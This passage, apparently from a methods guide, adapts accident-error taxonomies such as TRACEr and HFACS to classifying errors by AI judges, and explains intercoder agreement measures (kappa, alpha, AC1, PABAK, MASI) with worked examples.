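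TRACEr, a method for air traffic control, has more layers. *Development and application of a human error identification tool* (Shorrock and Kirwan, 2002) describes it as several related taxonomies built around a simple model of cognition. A summary, *Technique for the Retrospective and Predictive Analysis of Cognitive Errors*, lists separate taxonomies for external error modes, internal error modes, psychological mechanisms and the factors that shape performance, as well as for tasks, information and equipment.

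Suppose that a controller tells a pilot to climb to the wrong altitude. The coder's questions, and the evidence for each, would be roughly as follows:

1. What went wrong outwardly? The controller gave incorrect information, which the radio recording confirms.
2. Which mental function failed? The controller may have misread the display, forgotten the right altitude, made a poor plan or misspoken. The recording fits all four.
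3. Why did that function fail? Perhaps the controller expected a different altitude or was distracted. The coder would probably have to rely on the controller's account.
4. What made the error more likely? Staffing records and radar data can show whether traffic was heavy.

TRACEr uses flowcharts to take coders through such questions. Busse (2002) notes in a doctoral thesis that psychological taxonomies often give investigators little help with classifying, and flowcharts address this problem. They can make coders consider the same possibilities in the same order, but they can't replace a missing account of what the controller perceived.

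### From the cockpit to the organisation

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) extends the search for causes to supervisors and managers. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, using Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, the organisation, its supervisors, the condition of the crew and the crew's actions are layers with holes, and an accident happens when failures in several layers combine.

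Shappell and Wiegmann's 2000 text describes 17 categories on four levels. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) tested a later version with 19 categories, including two for the physical and technological environment. *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* (O'Connor, 2008) reports that the US military version adds 147 finer codes, called nanocodes. The military version also rearranges some of the categories.

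| Level | Question for the coder | Categories in HFACS | Finer codes in the military version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | What did the crew do wrong? | 5 | 16 |
| Preconditions | What about the crew or their surroundings contributed? | 7 | 92 |
| Unsafe supervision | How did supervisors contribute? | 4 | 19 |
| Organisational influences | Which decisions or habits of the organisation contributed? | 3 | 20 |
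| **Total** | | **19** | **147** |

The five categories of unsafe act are skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations and exceptional violations. A skill-based error resembles a slip or lapse, and a decision error resembles a mistake, so a coder again has to infer what the pilot intended. Ergai found that reliability was too low for five of the scheme's categories, including these two.

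Coders can assign categories from several levels to the same accident. For example, a pilot flying over dark water at night may have the illusion of being higher than they are. Shappell and Wiegmann treat the disorientation as a precondition, and the pilot's wrong response to it as a perceptual error. This keeps the act separate from the condition that contributed to it.

Coding the upper levels requires less guessing about what people were thinking but more evidence about their organizations. To call a violation routine, a coder must show that the person did it habitually and that supervisors tolerated it, and evidence of this may be missing. In the 1982 crash of an airliner into the Potomac River, the captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concerns about abnormal engine readings. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the airline's pairing of the two pilots may have contributed, but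 the official report did not specifically address this. A coder working from the report could classify the captain's decision but would have to speculate about whether the pairing played a role.

Finer codes do not remove the need for inference. Only 16 of the military codes concern the act itself. Some of these, such as "checklist error", may be visible in a recording. The preconditions include separate codes for "overconfidence" and "complacency", and a coder would need to know a lot about a pilot to tell the two apart. O'Connor found that naval aviators agreed poorly even on the codes that most of them applied.

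### One judge error on four facets

These schemes use different terms, but three facets recur: the visible form of an error, its inferred mechanism and the conditions that contributed to it. For evaluators, it makes sense to add direction, meaning whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. Reason makes the same distinction for equipment inspectors, who may overlook a defect or report one that does not exist.

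Consider an AI judge that sees only the final screen of a run. The agent created the folder that the user requested, but did so earlier in the run, and the judge rejects the run. A coder could classify the error like this:

| Facet | Question | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did the judge wrongly accept or reject the run? | False alarm | The verdict and the reference label |
| Visible form | What did the judge get wrong? | Gave no credit for a completed step | The verdict and the full record of the run |
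| Inferred mechanism | How did the judge arrive at the verdict? | Undetermined, though it may have assumed that a folder it couldn't see did not exist | The judge's written reasoning and further tests |
| Contributing condition | What made the error more likely? | The input left out the earlier screens | The judge's input and settings |

The first two codes require almost no inference. The fourth is also well supported, since the judge could not have seen the folder being created. The third has the least support, and the coder may not need it to recommend a repair.

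Relying on the last screenshot was a common fault among Wang and colleagues' judges, some of which received many screenshots. A judge that overlooks an earlier screenshot makes an error with the same direction and visible form as a judge that never received it, but the contributing conditions differ. Coding both errors only as "relied on the final screen" would hide that difference. Sending more screenshots is the obvious remedy for a judge that received only one, but it may not help a judge that already had them.

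Rasmussen and colleagues' distinction between causes and standing conditions is also useful here. If the developer always sends one screenshot, the limited input is a standing condition that makes errors more likely on every run where the evidence appears early, and the developer would need to redesign the input. If a software fault dropped the earlier screenshots from this run only, the fault is a cause, and the developer would need to fix the bug.

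An analyst using HFACS would also ask who chose to send a single screenshot, and why. The developer may have wanted to save money, which would fall under resource management. If the developer knew that the judge rejected good runs and didn't fix it, the error would also fall under failure to correct a known problem. The run's transcript would not contain this information, so a coder would need design documents, bug reports or interviews with staff.

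### What carries over to AI judges

Visible forms of error transfer easily to AI judges because they describe how a verdict relates to a record. A coder can check whether a judge ignored a required step, invented an event or gave a verdict that contradicts its own explanation, without assuming that the judge was careless or confused.

Contributing conditions transfer to AI judges too, and the evidence for them can be better than in most accident investigations. If the developer has saved everything, a coder can read the exact instructions, see every image the judge received and check which model version produced the verdict. Records of a pilot's training and fatigue are less complete. Organisational conditions are as hard to establish as in aviation, because they still concern people.

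The distinction between slips and mistakes transfers poorly to AI judges. Suppose one judge writes that the agent created the folder, but the judge's verdict is failure. This looks like a slip, since the verdict doesn't match the apparent plan. Another judge also returns failure, but writes that the task is incomplete because no folder is visible. This looks like a mistake. Both labels assume that the model was following its written text as a plan, and the transcript can't establish that. Coders can avoid this assumption by recording "verdict contradicts explanation" for the first judge and "explanation denies a completed step" for the second.

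Lapses and violations need similar treatment. When a judge fails to apply an instruction from the start of a long prompt, the verdict doesn't show whether the model lost track of the instruction or gave it too little weight. Calling the failure a violation would imply that it was deliberate. The label "did not apply an explicit instruction" covers both possibilities, and a coder can check it against the prompt.

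Rasmussen's levels depend on practice and conscious attention, so they have no direct equivalent for a language model. Reason's account of rule-based mistakes is easier to adapt. Reason says that people can misapply a good rule, apply a bad one or fail to apply a good one. For a judge, the rules are in its prompt or scoring form, and a coder can compare them with the verdict:

- If the form contained a suitable rule, the judge either misapplied it or did not apply it.
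- If the rule itself was wrong, the person who wrote the form needs to correct it.
- If the form had no rule for the case, as with the coffee company's cart defects, someone needs to add one.

This version keeps much of the original's practical value because each answer suggests a different fix. It also requires less speculation, although coders may still disagree about whether a vague rule covers a particular case.

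### The judge's written reasoning

Many judges explain their verdicts, and there is a reasonable case for using the explanations as evidence of mechanism. An explanation is available immediately, like the accounts that Norman tried to collect, and a developer can save one for every verdict. It can also contain specific claims that a coder can test. The judge in the cereal example wrote, falsely, that the agent had purchased the cereal, and coders could compare that claim with the run. If the judge had only written "success", they would have had to guess which part of the task it got wrong.

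If a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model produces the verdict, so a false statement in it can contribute to an error. This makes the reasoning better evidence of why the error occurred than an explanation written afterward, which cannot have influenced the verdict.

However, a model's explanation may be incomplete or wrong about the process that produced its verdict. Human accounts have the same weakness. Norman describes someone who thought of asking a companion to make more coffee, later complained that there was none, and then found out that they had never asked aloud. It is also unclear whether a model's explanation reports an internal process at all, as a person's account is meant to.

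One explanation can also fit several mechanisms. Suppose the judge in the folder case writes, "No folder is visible." That would be true of the final screen whether the judge received only that screen, overlooked an earlier one or misunderstood which screen mattered. Coders who all accept this explanation may agree closely because they are repeating the same text. Their agreement would show that they can identify the judge's stated reason, but the mechanism could still be something else.

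Researchers can test some explanations by running the judge again, which accident investigators cannot do with a crash. In the folder case, they could add the earlier screenshot and change nothing else. Models can give different answers to the same input, so researchers would need to test each version several times. If the judge usually rejects the run without the screenshot and usually accepts it with the screenshot, the missing image contributed to the error. If it still rejects the run, the explanation is at best incomplete. To test whether the written reasoning affects the verdict, researchers could also replace the sentence about the missing folder with a correct one and let the model continue from there.

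Changing the screenshot can support a claim about the input, and changing the sentence can support one about the effect of the text, but neither test reveals the whole process inside the model. A codebook can therefore have coders record the judge's stated reason separately from the inferred mechanism. Rasmussen and colleagues included "mechanism not identified" among their answers, and that is the right code for the folder case until someone has run the tests.

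## Measuring agreement between coders

To check whether coders apply a codebook the same way, researchers have two or more people label the same errors separately and then calculate how well the labels match. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng analyse 22 measures of agreement, 18 of which correct for agreement that could arise by chance. Different measures can give very different values for the same labels, mainly because their inventors defined chance differently. The differences are largest for rare categories, which matters for AI evaluators because some of their most harmful errors are uncommon.

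### Two coders and 200 errors

Suppose two coders read the same 200 errors by AI judges. For every error, each coder decides whether the judge invented an event, that is, cited something that did not happen in the run. Each coder finds ten such errors, but only four of these were found by both.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
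| **First coder: no** | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Call the four inner cells $a = 4$, $b = 6$, $c = 6$ and $d = 184$. Percent agreement is the share of cases on which the labels match:

$$P_o = \frac{a + d}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{188}{200} = 0.94$$

Nearly all of these matches are cases that neither coder put in the category. Positive agreement leaves those cases out:

$$\frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

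Each coder confirmed only 40% of the other's yes labels. An engineer collecting the invented events to look for a common cause would therefore get largely different sets from the two coders.

Percent agreement also depends on the number of categories. As Artstein and Poesio point out, coders who pick at random and use all categories equally will agree half the time with two categories, but only a third of the time with three. A scheme with fewer categories therefore tends to look more reliable.

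### What each coefficient takes chance to be

Most chance-corrected coefficients have the same form:

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the coders' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement worse than chance makes the coefficient negative. Since $P_o$ is 0.94 throughout the example, the coefficients differ only in $P_e$.

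Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, took chance to mean that each coder hands out labels at random, but at that coder's own usual rate. Both coders in the example say yes 5% of the time. By chance they would both say yes on 0.05 × 0.05 of the cases and both say no on 0.95 × 0.95:

$$P_e = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.37$$

Fleiss' kappa allows more than two coders. Despite its name, it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, in which all coders share a single rate for each category. If $m$ coders label each of $N$ cases, and $n_{ik}$ of them put case $i$ in category $k$, then

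$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{m(m-1)} \qquad\qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $k$. Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of coders who agree, averaged over the cases. For the two coders in the example, Fleiss' kappa is again 0.37. Now suppose a third coder gives exactly the same labels as the first. All three agree on 188 cases, and on the other 12 they split two to one, so that one pair in three agrees. $P_o$ becomes (188 + 4)/200 = 0.96 and the coefficient rises to 0.58. The second coder is as far from the others as before, so it is worth calculating agreement for each pair as well.

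Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For chance, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* puts all the labels from all the coders into one pool and pairs them without regard to the cases they came from. With two coders and a yes-or-no category, this gives

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0 n_1} = 1 - 399 \times \frac{12}{380 \times 20} = 0.37$$

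where $n$ is the number of labels (400), $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of no and yes labels, and $o_{01}$ is the number of cases on which the coders differ. The $n - 1$ makes a small correction for sample size. Alpha works with any number of coders and tolerates missing labels, which helps when nobody has time to code everything.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two coders with no missing labels. This is only approximately true, and the two diverge when coders use a category at different rates. Suppose the first coder had said yes 16 times and the second only 4 times, with all 4 shared. Percent agreement would still be 0.94 and alpha would still be 0.37, but kappa would be 0.38. The gap is small here, as it usually is in practice. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or Scott's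 pi for testing a coding scheme, because the aim is to learn how other coders would do with the same instructions. They consider Cohen's kappa useful for deciding how far to trust the labels on which two particular coders agree, since agreement is better evidence when the coders have different biases, as when an optimist and a pessimist both recommend a stock.

The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, treats chance as a coin toss. With two categories, $P_e$ is always 0.5, so

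$$\text{PABAK} = 2P_o - 1 = 0.88$$

The coefficient S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, is percent agreement on a different scale. It sets chance agreement at $P_e = 1/k$ for $k$ categories. Scott soon noticed that researchers could raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. With 94% agreement, S is 0.88 for two categories and 0.93 for ten, even if eight of the ten stay empty.

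Gwet's AC1 starts from the idea that coders guess only some of the time. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, supposes that a coder either knows the right category or picks one at random, and that agreement is due to chance when at least one coder has guessed. A guess between two categories produces agreement half the time. The share of cases that involve guessing is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread. If $p$ is the average share of yes labels, the estimate is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when half the labels are yes and falls towards 0 as the category becomes rare. In the example it is 0.19, so

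$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4p(1-p) = 0.095 \qquad\qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.94 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} = 0.93$$

| Measure | What it takes chance to be | Expected agreement | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No allowance for chance | None | 0.94 | How often did the labels match? |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder labels at random, at that coder's own rate | 0.905 | 0.37 | How far do these two coders agree beyond what their own rates would produce? |
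| Fleiss' kappa | All coders label at random, at one shared rate | 0.905 | 0.37 | How far do several interchangeable coders agree beyond that rate? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels come from one pool, regardless of the case | 0.905 | 0.37 | Could other coders reproduce the labels? |
| PABAK | Each coder tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.88 | How high is percent agreement on a scale where coin tossing scores 0? |
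| Gwet's AC1 | Coders guess on some cases, and on fewer when the category is rare | 0.095 | 0.93 | How much agreement is left if rare labels imply little guessing? |
| Positive agreement | No allowance for chance | None | 0.40 | When one coder says yes, how often does the other? |

### Why rare categories lower kappa

Kappa and positive agreement are close in the example because they largely measure the same thing. Artstein and Poesio show this for two coders who use a category equally often. If both say yes on a share $\delta$ of the cases, and each says yes alone on a share $\varepsilon$, then

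$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - (\delta + \varepsilon)}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.03, kappa is 0.40 − 0.03. The first term is the positive agreement, and the second is small when the category is rare, so kappa then depends almost entirely on whether the coders find the same few cases.

High percent agreement can occur with a kappa near or below zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *AdversaBench* (2026), three AI judges decided whether a language model had failed on each of a set of adversarial prompts. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of the prompts, yet their kappas ran from −0.05 to −0.11. One judge passed the model on one prompt, and the other two passed it on three each. The judges split on seven prompts in all, so no two passed the model on the same prompt. They agreed only on failures, which were so common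 that high agreement was likely even by chance. Similarly, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of legal summaries, although the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

Some researchers treat such values as a fault in the coefficient. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares AI judges with human labels for violations by programming agents. A judge built on Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two other measures. The paper attributes the negative values mostly to how rarely agents changed system settings or exhausted the computer's resources. Such rarity can make kappa negative even when the judges and the human coders nearly always agree, but it also leaves too few violations in the data to test whether the judges can recognise them.

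Artstein and Poesio argue that the low values are justified because reliable coders can tell categories apart, and to show this they need to agree on the rare cases.

Critics have a better argument in the fact that kappa can change when the coders do not. Gwet expresses the coefficients in terms of sensitivity (the share of true members that a coder labels as such), specificity (the share of non-members that a coder leaves out) and the true prevalence of the category. Suppose both coders have a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of cases whatever the prevalence, but the other figures vary:

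| True prevalence | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Share of a coder's yes labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The two coders are equally skilled in all three rows, so kappa is a poor measure of their skill. But the last column shows that the yes labels get worse as the category becomes rarer, because the coders' false positives outnumber the true cases. Kappa falls with the quality of the labels, while AC1 rises slightly, so kappa is more useful as a warning when deciding whether to use the labels. Sensitivity and specificity are more suitable for comparing coders across samples with different prevalence, if there is a trustworthy reference to calculate them from.

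### The dispute over chance correction

Some safety researchers reject chance correction altogether. In *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, which discusses coding schemes for accidents and other events, Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004) argue that trained coders do not guess. In their view, a coder reads the report, considers the categories and chooses one for a reason, so correcting for chance subtracts agreement that the coders reached by judgment.

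In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) raise the related objection that the most popular coefficients assume coders deliberately label at random as much as possible. They also report that almost all experts accept that percent agreement is flawed, but dispute whether an estimate of chance agreement should depend on the number of categories, how unevenly the cases fall among them, or the difficulty of the task.

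Ross and colleagues prefer simpler measures, such as the share of codes on which coders agree, or conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one coder uses a category given what the other coder did. In the example, the second coder says yes to 40% of the cases that the first coder marked yes, and no to 97% of the cases that the first marked no. If the first coder is an expert whose labels count as correct, these figures are the second coder's sensitivity and specificity.

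Conditional probabilities can show patterns that a single coefficient hides. Positive agreement is 0.40 in both versions, and kappa is nearly the same. But in the version where the first coder says yes 16 times and the second only 4 times, the first coder agrees with all of the second's yes labels, while the second agrees with only 4 of the first's 16. The second coder is probably reading the definition more narrowly, and the researchers could discuss where the boundary should lie.

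Defenders of kappa and alpha can reply that the chance term is a baseline, not a theory about what coders do. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* defines expected disagreement as what would occur if the labels had no connection with the properties of the cases. Alpha is zero both when coders label at random and when they try hard but can't tell the cases apart. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff describes reliability as the ability to rely on data. On this view, a researcher who wants to draw conclusions from the labels needs to know whether the labels carry information about the errors, not whether the coders made an honest effort.

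This reply seems right insofar as the labels are what matters. It also exposes a weakness in the coefficients meant to avoid the paradox, which can be high even when coders label at random. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of the 200 errors without reading any of them. On average, their percent agreement will be 0.905 and their kappa about 0, but their PABAK will be 0.81 and their AC1 0.90. The coders in the worked example have an AC1 of 0.93, which is only slightly higher.

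On Gwet's premises, coders who guessed would split the cases about evenly between yes and no, so a yes rate of 5% is itself a sign that they were not guessing. That may be true of coders who toss a coin in hard cases, but it is less convincing for coders who know that a category is rare, since they can say no whenever they are unsure. Gwet's own example has the same difficulty. Two raters agree that 118 of 125 people have a trait and disagree about the other 7. Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive given 94% agreement. AC1 is 0.94, even though the raters never agree that anyone lacks the trait.

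Reporting conditional probabilities avoids most of the dispute, because readers can supply the baseline themselves. A coder who marked 5% of cases at random would confirm about 5% of the other coder's yes labels. Confirming 40% is clearly better than that, but still poor. Publishing the four cell counts is even more useful, because anyone can calculate every measure from them.

Ross and colleagues also warn against correlating category totals. Some studies count how often each coder used each category and report the correlation between the two lists. The coders in the example have identical totals, 10 yes and 190 no, although they labelled 12 errors differently. Their totals would still be identical if they had no yes label in common. A high correlation shows that the coders used each category with similar frequency, which may only mean that both know which categories are common. It doesn't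 show that they would give a particular error the same label.

### Several labels for one error

All these formulas assume that each coder gives an error one label from a list, or a yes or no for one category. But many errors fit several categories. The judge in the cereal case overlooked part of the instruction and also reported a purchase that never happened. If one coder records both faults and another records only the overlooked instruction, a method that counts agreement only when the sets of labels are identical will treat this as complete disagreement.

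The simplest solution is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a coefficient for each. Artstein and Poesio describe a test of this approach by Core and Allen, who let coders tag each utterance in a dialogue for several functions independently. The coefficient was 0.76 for whether an utterance answered something, 0.42 for whether it expressed agreement and 0.15 for whether it committed the speaker to a future action. Separate coefficients help researchers see which definitions need work. But they don't show how well coders reproduce whole combinations of labels, and each rare category still has the prevalence problem.

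Alpha can instead give credit for partial agreement, because $D_o$ and $D_e$ can use any measure of distance between two labels. For sets of labels $A$ and $B$, one option is the Jaccard distance, which depends on the share of labels that the sets have in common:

$$d_J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a measure that also accounts for how the sets are related. It adds a second distance, $d_P$, which is 0 if the sets are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they only overlap and 1 if they share nothing. Artstein and Poesio give the MASI distance as the product of the two, $d_P \times d_J$. In the cereal case, one coder's set contains the other's and they share one label out of two, so the distance is 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.17. If the second coder had recorded the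 overlooked instruction and a third fault, the sets would overlap without either containing the other, and the distance would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44.

Some software calculates MASI differently, multiplying the two similarities and subtracting the result from 1. This gives the cereal case a distance of 1 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 0.67 instead of 0.17. Alpha will usually change as well, so a paper that reports "alpha with MASI distance" should print the formula it used. More generally, Artstein and Poesio found that different distance measures give different alphas for the same labels, and that there is no obvious way to choose between them. A researcher can make almost any scheme look better by trying several measures and reporting the highest alpha.

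Distances also suit categories ranked by severity or arranged in a hierarchy. Calling a critical error minor is worse than calling it serious, and a weighted kappa or an alpha for ranked categories can reflect that. For hierarchies, *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) calculates alpha separately for each layer of a taxonomy, which avoids choosing weights. In that study, several language models applied machine-made taxonomies to software engineering data, and agreement tended to fall in the deeper layers. If coders agree that an error concerns the task's instructions but disagree about which part, their counts at the upper level may still be usable.

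### Where an error starts and ends

When coders mark passages instead of labelling predefined cases, they can disagree about how many errors there are and where each one begins. For example, one coder might mark steps 10 to 14 of an agent's run as the part the judge misread, while another marks steps 12 to 16. They have probably noticed the same error, but a comparison that requires identical boundaries counts two unmatched passages.

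According to James, a common approach is to treat one coder's passages as correct and score the other's against them with F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 has the same formula as positive agreement, $2a/(2a + b + c)$. It conveniently omits $d$, which has no clear meaning here because nobody can count the passages that neither coder marked. The usual version of F1 requires exact matches, so the two passages in the example would score 0.

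Krippendorff's $\alpha_U$ is more tolerant. Artstein and Poesio explain that when two passages overlap, the disagreement is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts that do not overlap. The coders above each marked two steps that the other left out, so their disagreement is 2² + 2² = 8. If one coder marks five steps and the other marks none of them, the disagreement is 5² = 25. Squaring penalizes a completely missed error much more than a slightly shifted boundary. The method assumes that one coder's passages never overlap each other, so it cannot handle a small error inside a larger one.

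James also describes gamma, which first finds the best pairing between the two coders' passages and then combines differences in position with differences in category. Boundary edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one coder's divisions into the other's, and makes allowance for near misses. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Lease and colleagues, 2022) examines versions of alpha for more complicated labels, including boxes drawn around objects in images. A coder might draw a similar box around the part of a screenshot that a judge overlooked.

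Researchers can use ordinary kappa again if they cut a run into ready-made steps and ask coders to label each one as a boundary or not, but boundaries are rare, so the prevalence problem returns. In Artstein and Poesio's example with 50 utterances, two coders who divide the text into a few broad segments and differ by one position on a single boundary agree on 96% of utterances and have a coefficient of 0.65. Two others who mark many fine divisions agree on only 88% but have a coefficient of 0.75, though few people would say they agree better about the structure of the text.

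It usually helps to report separate figures for whether coders noticed the same errors, how closely the boundaries they marked match, and whether they chose the same category for errors they both found. The last figure covers only the shared errors, which are probably the easiest, so it will tend to overstate the scheme's reliability if the coders missed many of each other's cases.

### Sample size and confidence intervals

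The sample has 200 errors, but the kappa of 0.37 depends on the 16 that at least one coder marked yes. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.65, so the true value could be anywhere from close to chance to respectable. Halving the interval's width would take a sample of roughly 800 errors.

Researchers usually obtain confidence intervals for alpha by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the coded cases, with repeats, and recalculating alpha each time. With only four shared yes labels, some samples will contain only one or two of them, so alpha will vary widely. Both methods are approximate with so few cases. James calls for confidence intervals alongside any agreement figure, and for a rare category the interval may be more informative than the figure.

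Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff advises using a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two coders who each assign a category to 5% of errors will both choose it by chance on 0.25% of them. Five chance agreements would therefore take 2,000 errors, and each coder would assign the category about 100 times. Few studies of AI judges have collected that many errors in total, and Wang and colleagues tested their seven categories on 30.

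Researchers can save effort by adding cases that are likely to belong to the category, for example by searching the judges' explanations for claims that are inconsistent with the log. This gives the coders enough positive cases to show where they differ. But the higher prevalence will raise kappa even if the coders are no better than before, so the result does not apply to an ordinary sample. Researchers can report sensitivity and specificity from the enriched set if they have a reference label, or weight the cases to restore the original proportions. A search can also favour obvious cases, and then any measure will be too high.

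### Reading the value

Many papers translate a coefficient into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.2 are "slight", up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". The boundaries are a convention and have no mathematical basis. In the worked example, kappa and alpha are "fair" while PABAK and AC1 are "almost perfect", so an author who reports only the word could describe the same 200 pairs of labels either way.

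Other fields use stricter rules. Content analysts, who classify texts, long treated 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. That rule came from a book by Krippendorff, who later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio call deciding what counts as adequate agreement "little more than a black art". How accurate coders must be to meet a threshold also depends on how common the category is. The coders with 95% sensitivity and specificity would pass at 0.8 on a balanced category but fail badly on a rare one.

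A more informative way to judge a coefficient is to compare it with the agreement between human coders. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares an AI judge's kappa with the ten pairwise kappas among five human experts, and uses confidence intervals to avoid reading too much into small differences. This shows whether the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. The comparison is less helpful when the people agree poorly, because a judge can then match their level of agreement without being reliable.

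Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, base the required level of agreement on how much error a study can tolerate. They took 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video and simulated 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of random and systematic error, which let them relate each level of agreement to a level of error. A study of judge errors could do the same by simulating coders who confuse two categories at various rates and checking at what rate the confusion would change which repair comes first.

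### Pooled coefficients and shared mistakes

A single coefficient for a whole taxonomy can hide a category that coders apply inconsistently. Suppose the coders in the worked example had chosen between three categories: "invented event", "overlooked condition" and "ignored earlier screen", with the last two equally common. They agree on all 184 errors that neither of them called an invented event. In the 12 disagreements, one coder chose "invented event" and the other chose one of the remaining categories, split evenly between the two. Percent agreement is still 0.94. Expected agreement falls to 0.454 because there are now two common categories instead of one, so the pooled kappa is 0.89, but the kappa for "invented event" alone is still 0.37.

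In real data too, an overall kappa can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests AI judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 (whether the chatbot embellished the user's beliefs) to 0.97 (whether it failed to refer the user for help). Someone who relied on the overall figure would trust the counts of embellishment far too much.

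Coders can also agree closely because they use only a few categories. If a scheme has twelve categories and coders used only three, a high coefficient is evidence of reliability only for those three. Nakashima and colleagues therefore report the share of labels that coders used at least once, which was between 86% and 98% for the taxonomies they tested.

Validation studies of AI judges that report only raw agreement inflate their results in a different way, by counting agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance, by 33 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark.

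Agreement coefficients cannot detect a mistake that all the coders share. Suppose a judge writes that the agent opened the settings page, but none of the saved screenshots shows it, so both coders say that the judge invented the event. In fact, the agent opened the page between two screenshots, and the judge correctly inferred this from the next action. Adding a third coder with the same screenshots would make the agreement look stronger without making the label more accurate. Checking some of the agreed cases against a fuller record, such as the log of the agent's commands, could reveal the mistake.

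Coders who have worked together for a long time are especially likely to share interpretations that are not in the written definitions. Krippendorff therefore recommends using at least three coders, chosen by stated criteria, who work alone from instructions fixed in advance. Artstein and Poesio note that computational linguists often break these rules by using experts who know the purpose of the research or by letting coders discuss difficult cases as they go. Discussion may well improve the final labels, but researchers need to calculate agreement from the labels coders gave before they talked, because agreement afterwards partly reflects persuasion.

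## How well coders agree when they classify accidents and defects

Researchers have tested schemes for classifying accidents and software defects by asking people to apply them separately to the same cases. With HFACS, a four-level scheme for human factors in accidents, agreement across studies has ranged from about a third of cases to nearly all of them. The scheme is still in use, and *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews its applications in transport. Much of the spread in agreement probably comes from differences in what researchers asked coders to do, so these results can help anyone planning to code the errors of AI judges.

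### A favourable test of HFACS

Early studies of HFACS found good agreement. Ergai recounts that three raters classified the causes of military aviation accidents while the system was still in development. Kappa between pairs of raters rose from 0.65–0.70 in the first studies to 0.93–0.95 in later ones, probably because the definitions had improved. Five raters later classified more than 6,000 causes of private and other non-airline accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. But there were few raters, and many were specialists, so their agreement may be due to who they were.

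Ergai therefore recruited 125 safety professionals from several industries who had just finished a two-day HFACS course. Each of them classified 95 short statements, five for each of the 19 categories, drawn from accident reports in fields from shipping to hotels. In one statement, a captain chose to continue fishing despite severe weather forecasts and the ship's exposed location. The accident report also included the wind speed, the wave height and when the crew worked that night, but Ergai had already picked out the cause, so the coders only had to name its category.

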